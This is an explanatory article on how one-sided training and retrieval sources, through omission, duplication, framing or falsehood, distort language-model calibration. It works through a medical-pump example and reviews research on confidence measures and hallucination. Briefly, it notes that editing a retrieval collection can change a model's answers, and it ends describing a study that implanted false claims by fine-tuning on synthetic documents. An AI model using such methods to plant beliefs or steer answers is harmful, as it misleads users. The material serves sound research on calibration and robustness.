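# How one-sided training and retrieval sources affect the calibration of language models

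## What are calibration and a one-sided record?

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the forecast events happen. A weather service is calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days for which it forecast an 80% chance of rain. A large language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next, can be tested the same way if its answers come with probabilities. About 80% of the answers to which it gave an 80% probability should be right. If only 60% are, the model is overconfident.

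People wrote, kept and published the text behind those answers, and some of them had a stake in the answer. Companies keep the archives of their own accidents, governments run newspapers, and medical journals have tended to publish trials in which the drug worked over trials in which it failed. A one-sided record is a body of documents whose writers, keepers or publishers were more likely to include items favouring one conclusion.

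A one-sided record can tilt a model's answers toward the favoured conclusion, and it can separately move the model's confidence away from the rate at which its answers are right. Suppose a model puts the chance that a medical pump is safe at 50%, but at 60% when given the manufacturer's brochure. This shift toward the manufacturer's conclusion is a lean. Whether the 60% is also a calibration error depends on how often claims the model rates at 60% prove true, which nobody can tell from that figure alone. Lean is much easier to measure than calibration error because it doesn't require knowing the true answers.

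### Scoring a set of forecasts

Take a model that answers 100 factual questions and attaches one of three confidence levels to each answer. The figures are invented.

| Confidence given | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 points |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 10 points |
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 20 points |

A reliability diagram plots this table with confidence on the horizontal axis, the share correct on the vertical axis, and one point for each row. A perfectly calibrated model has all its points on the diagonal. A model is overconfident where its points fall below the diagonal and underconfident where they fall above it. Here the 50% point is on the diagonal and the other two are below it, with the 90% point furthest away.

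Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, write the ideal as a condition: among answers with confidence p, the probability of being right is p, for every p from 0 to 1. The usual measure of distance from that ideal is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin:

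ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right in bin − mean confidence in bin|

For the table, the ECE is 0.20 × 0 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.13. This result depends somewhat on the bin boundaries, and because the ECE uses absolute values, it doesn't show whether the errors are overconfident or underconfident. Subtracting accuracy from average confidence gives a signed gap that shows the overall direction, here 76% − 63% = 13 points of overconfidence. The two figures match only because no row is underconfident. If there were errors in both directions, the signed gap could be zero even with a large ECE.

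The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with a right answer coded 1 and a wrong one 0. Lower is better. A right answer at 90% adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong answer at 90% adds 0.81. The three rows of the table add 5, 7.5 and 12.5, which makes 25 over 100 answers, or a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who gave every answer a probability of 50% would also score 0.25.

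### Accuracy and ranking are different things

The model in the table is right 63 times in 100. If it had given every answer 63% confidence, its ECE would be zero and its Brier score would improve to 0.233, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to check. It would lack discrimination, the tendency to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. AUROC is 0.5 when every answer has the same confidence and 1 when every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. The model in the table has an AUROC of about 0.59.

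Calibration does not require accuracy either. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) describes a training run that rewarded only low calibration error. The model drifted toward random guessing, with an ECE near zero and 25% of its answers right.

A recent mathematics experiment found the reverse, with fair ranking and very poor calibration. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve, and then try to resolve them. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, its average forecast was 62%, but it solved only nine, about 10%. The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than if it had forecast 50% for every problem. The AUROC was 0.714, so a mathematician with limited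 computing time would still have done well to start with the problems the model rated highest. Nine successes is a small number, and the model kept only problems it rated highly, which by itself tends to inflate the gap between forecasts and results.

The Brier score mixes these properties, and meteorologists have long split it into parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

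Calibration error here is the average squared gap between each group's confidence and its share of correct answers. Resolution is how far those shares spread around the overall share, and uncertainty is how unpredictable the questions are as a set. In the table, the score is 0.023 − 0.006 + 0.233 = 0.250. Most of it comes from the unpredictability of the questions, and the ability to tell them apart lowers it by only 0.006.

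Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, report a case in which the confidence measure with the lower ECE had the worse resolution. On 842 questions put to small Qwen models, the confidence that the models stated in words had an ECE of 0.033, against 0.068 for a score based on agreement among repeated answers. But stated confidence stayed close to 28%, the share of questions the models got right, and its resolution was half that of the agreement score. It also had a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). A low ECE on its own is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence is lower when it is likely to be wrong.

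In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished four-option questions. They stress that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but this is thin evidence that accuracy and calibration differ, because the top two models have the same rounded Brier score of 0.103. Their more telling result is that five of the 15 models scored worse than someone would by guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence each time.

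### Three ways to read a model's confidence

A person who says "I'm 80% sure" has given the only figure available. A language model offers at least three, and they often differ.

One way to measure a model's confidence is to read its token probabilities. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. For a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "B" serves as the model's confidence in answer B. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on medical licensing questions, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time when it gave its chosen option a probability of about 0.96, while its predecessor GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time at a similar probability. Confidence is harder to measure this way in free text, because the probability applies to a particular wording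 rather than to the answer's meaning. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, the correct answer "devoted" received a probability of 0.04 and the near-synonym "dedicated" received 0.94.

Stated confidence is a probability the model writes in words or numbers when prompted. It works with any chat model, even if its maker withholds token probabilities. But the number is itself generated text, and it changes with the form of the request. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels, and as a choice to answer or pass when a wrong answer lost two points. The three measures barely correlated, with coefficients between −0.07 and 0.25. The models wrote 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, but passed on more than a quarter of those questions when errors lost points.

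The remaining method is to ask the same question several times with some randomness switched on and see how often the answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, refined this by comparing the meanings of the answers, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as agreement. They present it as a way to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next. It misses errors that the model makes every time. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested two models on 99 trivia questions and drew three extra answers for each. All three extra answers repeated the mistake in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. The counts are tiny, but repeated errors matter here because if nearly every document a model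 has learned from supports the same wrong claim, its answers will probably agree on it.

The three readings disagree because they measure different quantities: how probable a wording is at one point in a text, what number the model produces on request, and how concentrated its answers are. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The average token score rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

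Studies disagree even about which measure gives higher confidence. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports stated confidence 25 to 60 points above token probabilities on the same answers, while other researchers have found token probabilities to be higher. No measure is consistently best at separating right answers from wrong ones either. Agreement did better than stated confidence in the Qwen experiment but clearly worse in the trivia test. A finding about "the model's confidence" therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure the experimenters used.

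### How well calibrated models are to begin with

To tell whether a one-sided record has made models more overconfident, we need to know how overconfident they were already. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) provide a good baseline in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* because they preregistered the study, committing to their main analyses in advance. They collected stated confidence from 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models' stated confidence in their preferred answers was 88%, and 79% of those answers were right.

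That nine-point excess combines errors in both directions. GPT-4o averaged 86% confidence on logic puzzles from a law school admission test but got only 36% of them right. On reading-comprehension questions, it averaged 79% confidence and got 93% right. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people, overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones, and call it the hard-easy effect. It arises when difficulty affects accuracy more than it affects confidence.

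Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty and little else. The model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true probability comes from United States life tables. The models' average confidence was 34% for the one-year window, where the true probability was 10%, and 81% for the 20-year window, where it was 92%. Models that reason at length before answering did much better, with an ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for ordinary chat models. Some of these reasoning models had apparently memorised the life tables, but the hard-easy effect remained when the researchers excluded those responses.

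Newer models can still be overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, though Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when given clean evidence.

The hard-easy effect can also confound experiments on skewed evidence. Misleading documents make questions harder, and harder questions produce overconfidence regardless of why they are hard. A fair comparison needs a control with equally difficult questions and balanced documents.

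### How text reaches a model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model processes an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to give more probability to the token that actually comes next. This tends to produce calibration as a by-product, and Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. If a model gave 70% to answers that were correct 60% of the time, lowering those probabilities would improve its predictions, and training should make such an easy improvement. In their experiments, models with only pretraining were well calibrated when they replied in a word or a sentence, as measured by agreement among sampled answers. But pretraining improves the prediction of text, so where the text leaves out most failures, the same pressure would push the model toward the failure rate in the text rather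 than the real one.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material, often example conversations or human judgements of which reply is better. It also changes the weights, and it can worsen calibration even without one-sided documents. Nakkiran and colleagues found that tuning models to follow instructions by reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred outputs, systematically broke the calibration they had after pretraining. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* reports a calibration error of 0.195 for a model tuned on preferred and rejected replies, and 0.024 for a version tuned again to improve calibration.

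Retrieval does not change a model's weights. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program fetches documents from a collection and adds them to the prompt, and the model uses them to answer the question. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends the method for hospitals because it ties answers to a pre-approved set of sources. This safeguard depends on the judgment of whoever approves the sources. Someone can also change the model's answers about a product by editing the collection, without any training.

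### Four kinds of skew

If the maker of the medical pump assembles all the documents on the pump's safety, the collection can mislead in four ways, and real collections usually mix them.

The maker can omit some of the failures. Omission can be described by filing rates. A filing rate is the probability that an event of a given kind enters the record, so an archive that includes every success and a quarter of the failures has filing rates of 100% and 25%. The maker can also file every failure once but repeat each success in a press release, a brochure and a dozen reprints. This makes the volume of text unequal, although no event is missing. Slanted framing keeps the events and their numbers but describes them in the maker's favor, so a pump that stopped becomes "an isolated case of user error". Documents can also state falsehoods, such as that no pump has ever stopped.

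A careful reader can partly detect most of these problems from the documents themselves. False statements may contradict other documents, loaded wording is visible, and a program can count reprints. Omission is the hardest to detect because every document can be true. A fact-checker could verify each report in the pump archive, and a model could quote them all faithfully, but the failure rate they suggest would still be far too low. Michael and colleagues use "unknown unknowns" for relevant knowledge that a model lacks without being aware of the lack, and an omitted failure report fits that description. A bigger archive doesn't help if the same people fill it by the same rules, because it adds more true, reassuring documents while the same share of reports is still missing.

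## Why does selected evidence produce overconfidence?

Suppose the maker of the medical pump knows of 1,000 times a hospital used it. The pump worked 800 times and failed 200 times, a true failure rate of 20%. The maker files a report on every success but on only a quarter of the failures. The archive then holds 800 reports of successes and 50 of failures, so failures make up 5.9% of the reports (50 ÷ 850).

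Suppose an ideal reasoner reads this archive. It makes no mistakes in probability, but it assumes the reports are a random sample of what happened, which economists call selection neglect. It concludes that the pump fails about 5.9% of the time, so it is 94% confident that the pump will work for the next patient. The pump actually works for 80% of patients. This 14-point gap is overconfidence in the strict sense, and it can arise even when every document is true and the assumption about sampling is the reasoner's only error.

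The error grows quickly as reports accumulate. Suppose a reasoner considers failure rates of 20% and 5.9% equally likely, then sees 85 reports in the archive's proportions, 80 successes and five failures. If it treats them as a random sample, each success is 1.18 times as likely under the lower rate, and each failure is 3.4 times as likely under the higher one. Combining these ratios across all 85 reports gives odds of about 975 to 1 for the lower rate, which is wrong.

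A reasoner that knows the filing rule does the same multiplication with different ratios. If the true rate is 20%, it expects failures to make up 5.9% of the archive. If the true rate is 5.9%, it expects them to make up only 1.5%, because the maker would have dropped most of those failures too. Five failures in 85 reports therefore favor 20%, the correct rate, at odds of about 22 to 1. The two reasoners reach different conclusions from the same documents only because they hold different beliefs about the filing.

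### More documents don't help

A statistician would put a margin of error around the 5.9%. For 2,000 reports, the usual 95% interval is

0.059 ± 1.96 × √(0.059 × 0.941 ÷ 2,000) = 0.059 ± 0.010

or about 4.9% to 6.9%, nowhere near the true 20%. With only 20 reports, one of them about a failure, an exact version of the interval runs from 0.1% to about 25% and still includes the truth. With 20,000 reports it narrows to between 5.6% and 6.2%. The formula allows for luck in which cases ended up in the sample, and that kind of error shrinks as reports accumulate. The error from the filing rule stays at 14 points. A small one-sided archive can leave a careful reasoner suitably unsure, while a large one makes it sure of a false figure.

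Evidence selected in the same direction can produce either underconfidence or overconfidence about individual cases, depending on how strong the selection is and which outcome is more common. If a pump works 80% of the time and the archive holds every failure but only a quarter of the successes, half the reports describe failures. The reasoner would give the pump a 50% chance of working, which is underconfident. If the archive instead held only a tenth of the successes, 71% of its reports would describe failures. The reasoner would then predict failure with 71% confidence and be right 20% of the time.

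### Testing on the same archive

Developers usually test a model on held-out cases, which are examples set aside before training. If these cases come from the same archive, the test can't reveal the problem, because the maker's filing rule selected them too. About 5.9% of the held-out reports describe failures, the same rate the reasoner forecast, so its calibration looks perfect.

The test also penalises a forecaster that gives the right probability. The table compares the misled reasoner with a forecaster that predicts the true 20% for every case.

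| Forecast chance of failure | ECE on the archive | Brier score on the archive | ECE in real use | Brier score in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9% | 0 | 0.055 | 0.141 | 0.180 |
| 20% | 0.141 | 0.075 | 0 | 0.160 |

The misled forecaster scores better than the accurate one on both measures when tested on the archive, but worse on both in real use. A developer who chose between the models by their archive scores would therefore choose the wrong one. Adjusting the accurate model to match the held-out cases would be just as harmful, because it would lower a correct forecast of 20% to 5.9%.

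### Undoing the selection

The correction is simple for anyone who knows the filing rates. It is easiest in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

true odds of failure = odds in the archive × (filing rate of successes ÷ filing rate of failures)

The archive has 50 failures and 800 successes, so the odds of failure in it are 50 ÷ 800 = 0.0625. The maker filed all the successes but only a quarter of the failures, so correcting for this multiplies the odds by 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4. The corrected odds are 0.25, a probability of 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 20%.

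The trouble is that the 0.25 appears nowhere in the archive. Someone who knows only that the maker files every success has to guess the filing rate for failures, and each guess gives a different answer:

| Assumed filing rate for failures | Implied true failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 38% |
| 0.25 | 20% |
| 0.50 | 11% |
| 0.75 | 8% |
| 1.00 | 6% |

Every row fits the archive equally well, because each combination of filing rate and failure rate produces the same 5.9% of failures. Statisticians call such a quantity "not identified", meaning that even an unlimited supply of the same kind of data would not determine its value. A reasoner should bring in a prior belief about how often companies file their failures, but the archive won't correct that belief if it is wrong.

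An outside count of how often the pump was used can put bounds on its failure rate. Suppose the hospital's purchasing office knows that staff used the pump 1,000 times. With 850 reports on file, 150 are missing. If the maker files every success, all 150 are failures, and the rate is (50 + 150) ÷ 1,000 = 20%. If some successes may be missing as well, the number of failures is between 50 and 200, and the rate is between 5% and 20%. That range is still wide, but finding it didn't require knowing how any particular missing case turned out.

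### Counting copies as separate evidence

A reasoner can also become overconfident when no evidence has been left out, by counting copies of one source as independent. Suppose a test report is three times as likely to appear if a pump is safe as if it isn't. A reader who starts at even odds should move to 3 to 1, or 75%, after seeing it. If a trade magazine, a distributor and two news sites then reprint the report, a reader who treats all five as independent multiplies by three five times and gets 243 to 1, or 99.6%. The correct figure is still 75%, because the reprints would have appeared whether or not the original was right.

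Statisticians call the logarithm of such a ratio the weight of evidence, because the logarithms add when the ratios are multiplied. Counting five copies as five reports multiplies the weight by five. A reader who makes this mistake on many questions will usually reach the same conclusions as a careful reader, but with far too much confidence. About 75% of the claims that reader rates at 99.6% will be true.

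Most real duplication is partial. Two articles may draw on the same press release and each add an interview. If *n* documents have errors with an average correlation of *r*, averaging them is worth only as much as averaging

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. A hundred documents with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two. Adding more never takes the total above 1 ÷ *r*, which is two in this case, so a model that has read ten thousand articles on a subject may have much less to go on than the number suggests.

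Removing duplicates corrects the margin of error but does not recover omitted reports. If the 2,000 reports were five copies each of 400 originals, the correct interval would be about 3.6% to 8.2%, which is wider than before but still well below 20%. Copying one side more than the other also shifts the estimate itself. If the maker published each of its 800 successes five times and each of its 50 filed failures once, failures would make up only 1.2% of the documents.

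### An outside reference for drug trials

Medical journals prefer to publish favourable trials, which makes the published literature a real example of selected evidence. Usually nobody can check how far this distorts the average result, because the unpublished trials are unavailable. Antidepressants are an exception, because a 2018 review by Cipriani and colleagues included unpublished trials recovered from regulators and drug companies. *External anchors reveal target-population effects hidden by published clinical-trial evidence* (Dan, Nakano and Hoshino, 2026) used that collection to test a correction for selective publication.

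The data include 83 comparisons of a drug with a placebo, 71 published and 12 unpublished. Each effect is the difference between the drug and placebo groups on a depression scale, divided by the spread of patients' scores. The mean effect was 0.36 in the published comparisons and 0.19 in the unpublished ones. Standard pooling, which gives more weight to more precise trials, gave an effect of 0.31 for the published comparisons, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.37. Pooling all 83 comparisons gave 0.248, just below that interval.

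The correction for publication bias relies on the placebo groups. Trials whose placebo patients are more severely ill tend to report larger drug effects, so if journals prefer large effects, these trials will be overrepresented among published trials. Someone who knows from another source how ill placebo patients usually are can measure this excess and use it to estimate how strongly publication favoured large effects.

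To test the method, Dan and colleagues removed the 12 unpublished comparisons and fitted the model to the other 71. The model estimated an effect of 0.22, with an interval of 0.15 to 0.30, which contains the all-trials figure. Correction methods that use only the published results gave estimates ranging from 0.03 to 0.35. One would expect such a spread if the published trials alone do not determine the effect and each method's estimate depends on its own assumptions.

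Three limitations make this success less impressive. A second way of pooling all 83 comparisons gives 0.285 instead of 0.248, which is closer to the uncorrected 0.31 than to the corrected 0.22. The reference also came from the placebo groups of the published trials, so the test provides little evidence about how well a fully independent reference would work. Finally, there may be missing comparisons beyond the 12 that were recovered.

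According to the preprint, an outside reference can identify the relative pattern of selection, such as how many times more likely a strongly positive trial is to be published than a weak one, but not the share of all completed trials that are published. The pump archive has the same limit. If the maker filed half its successes and an eighth of its failures, the archive would have the same proportions, and the correction would still be a factor of four. That ratio is enough to recover the failure rate, but not the number of missing cases.

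To estimate the absolute rate, the researchers used a registry, a public list that includes trials whether or not their results are published. Like the purchasing office's count of 1,000 uses, the registry supplies the total. Of 241 completed antidepressant trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the United States registry, they found results for between 141 and 178 (59% to 74%), depending on how loosely they matched articles to trials. They treat this as a lower bound because some results exist only in regulators' files.

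The method also relies on assumptions that can't be fully tested with the data. Whether a trial is published must not depend directly on how ill its placebo patients were, after accounting for its reported effect and design. The reference must describe the patients in all completed trials, including the unpublished ones. If researchers enrolled sicker patients than the reference describes, the method will wrongly attribute the difference to selective publication.

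The insomnia results show how much the choice of reference can matter. Published trials of sleeping pills give an estimate of about 17 extra minutes of sleep. Correcting for selection reduces this to 7.5 minutes, and restating the result for the reference population, whose insomnia is milder, reduces it to −3.5 minutes, with an interval that includes zero. More than half of the drop comes from changing which patients the estimate describes. The researchers reported no corrected estimate for patients' own ratings of sleep quality because the trials used 21 different scales and no outside reference existed.

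### When silence is bad news

A reader who knows the motives of whoever selected the evidence can sometimes do without outside data by assuming the worst about anything missing. In *Good News and Bad News*, the economist Paul Milgrom (1981) modelled a salesman who can conceal any piece of information about a product but can't lie, and a buyer who knows that the salesman wants to sell as much as possible. Milgrom proved that, if each side responds sensibly to the other, the salesman reveals everything that matters to the buyer's decision. He credits Sanford Grossman, who studied warranties, with essentially the same argument.

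Suppose four companies make pumps with failure rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, and each can prove its own rate. If buyers assume that a silent company has the average rate, about 19%, the two best companies will publish their figures. Buyers will then expect a silent company to have a rate of 30%, the average of the remaining two, so the company at 20% will publish too. Only the worst company stays silent, and buyers can infer that its rate is 40%.

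This depends on the buyer noticing that something is missing. If readers of an archive could notice too, selection would do little harm. Milgrom points out that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggests varying how much information the salesman has in a way the buyer can't check, and leaves that case for others. Someone reading the 850 pump reports is in that harder position, because nothing in the archive shows that another 150 are missing.

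*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes what happens when a seller's test is sometimes inconclusive. Sellers who know their product is good say so. Those who know it is bad stay quiet, and buyers can't distinguish them from sellers whose tests were inconclusive. Suppose half of all pumps are good and 70% of tests give a clear result. The silent sellers are then the 35% who know their pump is bad and the 30% whose tests were inconclusive, half of whom have good pumps. The chance that a silent seller's pump is good is therefore 15 ÷ 65, or 23%. That is lower than the original 50%, but buyers would put the chance at zero if the seller revealed a bad result, so sellers with bad pumps benefit from staying quiet.

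The buyer who works this out has lost information but is still calibrated, since 23% of the silent sellers' pumps are good. Concealment causes miscalibration only when the reader misjudges how much is concealed. A buyer who took silence as neutral and stayed at 50% would overestimate the chance of a good pump by 27 points.

Limited attention also weakens the result. Milgrom considers a buyer who can absorb only some of the salesman's information, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman always presents the most favourable items. The buyer should therefore assume that everything left out is no better than the worst item shown. Suppose a mediocre pump passes each safety test half the time, a good one passes 90% of the time, and the maker runs 20 tests and presents three passes. A buyer who thinks there were only three tests will calculate odds of almost six to one in favour of the good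 pump. But nearly any mediocre pump will pass at least three of 20 tests, so the three results are almost no evidence that the pump is good. A language model that answers from a handful of retrieved documents faces the same problem if the owner of the collection decides which documents it can find.

### People mostly forget what they can't see

The theory also assumes that readers are suspicious, and experiments suggest that many people aren't suspicious enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had one player decide whether to reveal a piece of information to another. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers assumed the withheld information was better than it was, at least without repeated feedback. Senders expected this, and on average they predicted receivers' actions accurately. Full disclosure therefore broke down because withholding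 bad news worked, which the theory rules out.

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) told participants exactly how their evidence was selected, so they didn't have to guess at motives. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants had to estimate their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them the remaining numbers on the side of 100 they had guessed, adding some from the other side only if there were fewer than three. Participants had to answer questions about these rules correctly before they could start.

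In one round, a participant who followed the first number saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. But two numbers were missing. Under the rules both had to be below 100, and the best guess for each was 70. Including them brings the estimate down to 110, which was also the true answer. A control group saw the same four numbers plus two 70s, so it had the same information without having to infer it. The control group's median estimate was 110, and the median for those who had to infer the missing numbers was 120.

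That median combines people who behaved differently. Enke worked out which rule best described each person, and 60% either accounted for the missing numbers correctly or ignored them and averaged the numbers on the screen. Relatively few made a partial correction. This suggests that the missing numbers often didn't cross people's minds, and other versions of the experiment support that interpretation. When the arithmetic was harder, more people neglected the missing numbers, even though working out what was missing was no harder. An on-screen reminder to consider the unseen numbers cut the neglect by about half.

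Selection neglect also occurs when other people's choices determine what evidence someone sees. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong evidence of this in an investment game where players could learn from others' results. The bias was worse when the other players were more sophisticated. This is likely because skilled investors avoid bad projects, so their results make investing look safer than it is for someone less skilled.

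These experiments mostly measure errors in people's estimates and choices. They don't establish how sure people felt, so they are stronger evidence of bias than of overconfidence. The evidence is also mixed on whether experience helps. Jin and colleagues say their finding applies without repeated feedback, so people might learn if they get it. But when Enke gave participants the true answer after each of three practice rounds, they neglected the missing numbers just as much in later rounds.

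## How does skewed training text shape a model's confidence?

Enke's participants knew the rule that determined which numbers were hidden from them, but many ignored it. In pretraining, a language model receives only the text, without a rule describing what was left out.

### Training toward the frequencies in the text

Suppose the training data includes the pump maker's 850 reports, and each one ends with the word "worked" or "failed". Just before that last word, the model has a probability for each. Training then charges a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Researchers call this penalty log loss or cross-entropy. If the model always gives "failed" a probability of *q*, its average loss on the archive is

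loss = −0.059 × ln(*q*) − 0.941 × ln(1 − *q*)

The average loss per report is lowest, at 0.224, when *q* is 0.059, the share of failures in the archive. At the true rate of 0.20, the loss is 0.305. Training will therefore push a model that starts with the right rate toward the wrong one, because the loss is calculated from only the 850 reports, not all 1,000 uses of the pump.

Nakkiran and colleagues use this pressure toward easy improvements to explain calibration after pretraining. They proved a general version for whole answers grouped by meaning: a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no adjustment based on its confidence would reduce its loss on that set. To apply this result to real models, they assume that pretraining finds the improvements that are easy to learn. This assumption has partial theoretical support but no full proof. Their more than 650 experiments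 support the explanation, and even small pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly.

Their test questions were trivia and mathematics problems with correct reference answers, so matching those answers also meant matching the facts. The theorem also holds for questions whose answers the pump's maker chose, but a model that passes on those questions is calibrated to the maker's answers, whether or not they are correct.

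The explanation also requires the model to be able to predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed. Models usually can't do this when they work through a mathematics problem step by step. On school problems, pretrained models that reasoned first became underconfident. The most common answer across 50 attempts was almost always right, but it often had only a weak plurality.

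### Why a calibrated model still makes things up

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, define calibration relative to naturally occurring text, whether or not that text is true. A model is calibrated if the pieces of information it generates with a probability of about *z* occur, on average, in a fraction *z* of that text.

They proved that a model calibrated in this sense must generate falsehoods at a certain rate, even if every training document is true. The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule could predict, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday. Some of these facts are missing from the training sample. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing puts the probability that the next fact will be new at about the share of the sample made up of facts that appeared exactly once. A calibrated model has to leave roughly that much probability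 for statements it hasn't seen. But it can't distinguish the true ones from the plausible false ones, and there are far more false ones, so most of that probability goes to falsehoods.

With at least 99% probability over the choice of *n* training documents,

rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7 ÷ √*n*

If half the posts about lunch appear only once, a calibrated model will fabricate about half of its statements about lunch. The result applies only to large collections, because the last term is already 0.24 for 850 documents. The proof also assumes that the documents are independent samples of the language, that each contains at most one fact, and that unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true.

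The bound doesn't require errors on facts that appear many times, which matters if a publisher repeats one side. Suppose a pump's maker keeps a large archive in which it reprints every success report but files each failure report only once. Because only the failures appear once, a calibrated model should invent failure reports more often than success reports. The theorem doesn't determine whether the invented reports would make the pump look better or worse.

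Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer prompts and can reply "I don't know". They also made the argument more general by treating the model as a classifier, which accepts a statement if the model's probability for it is above a threshold. The test set is half valid statements and half random errors. They showed that

rate of false statements ≥ 2 × classification error − (valid answers ÷ possible errors) − δ

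If a model misclassified 10% of claims about birthdays, about 20% of the birthdays it generated would be false, minus two small corrections. A model can misclassify claims because the facts are rare or because it is too weak for the task, as when it predicts each word from only the previous two.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output and the share of the training text that lie above the threshold. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the steepness of the training loss as the probabilities above the threshold are rescaled. If δ isn't zero, some rescaling would lower the loss, so training should make δ small. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large because its output doesn't match the training text.

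An auditor can estimate δ by comparing a sample of the training text with a sample of the model's output. This check fails for a one-sided record because both samples reflect the same filing rule. A test on held-out reports fails for the same reason.

Both proofs assume that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues discuss false training text only briefly, under the heading "garbage in, garbage out", and expect it to raise error rates. The pump archive meets the proofs' assumption because every report in it is true. However, the theorems bound only the error of inventing false reports, so they don't cover the wrong failure rate, which comes from true reports.

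### Wording is not the same as events

The pump example is unusually simple because every report describes one use of the pump. In most text, reports don't match events one to one. Newspapers report plane crashes and rarely mention safe landings, so a model that treated the frequency of reports as the frequency of events would expect most flights to crash. A government can also print one account in hundreds of outlets, which increases the number of reports without changing what happened.

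A model asked for a pump's failure rate generates text that tends to follow such a question, perhaps a figure from its brochure or one typical of similar devices, rather than counting failure reports. Training with log loss pushes the probability the model gives each wording toward how often that wording appears in similar contexts. The gap between that frequency and the probability of the event depends on who writes about the event and why.

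Models also carry over what they learn from one source to another. A model trained on recall notices and on reports of other companies concealing defects might give the pump a higher failure rate than its maker's archive implies. Minimizing the training loss doesn't rule this out, because the loss covers the whole corpus and the archive may be a tiny part of it. Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibration on a given kind of question only if such questions make up a reasonable share of the pretraining text. Text on a rare subject has little influence on training, so the model's confidence about that subject may come mostly from text on other subjects.

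*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) models cases in which an association common in pretraining text overrides the answer the prompt supports. The framework covers which answer the model gives, but not how confident it is.

### Implanting a false claim by fine-tuning

Researchers have trained models on false claims to see how much one-sided text can change a model. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would come to treat such a claim like something it had learned in pretraining. Their 24 claims ranged from plausible news events to a false law of gravity. One was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

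For each claim, the researchers started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. A language model turned the description into 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model from Meta, to predict the text. For comparison, they also stated the claim persuasively in the prompt and, separately, edited the model's weights directly.

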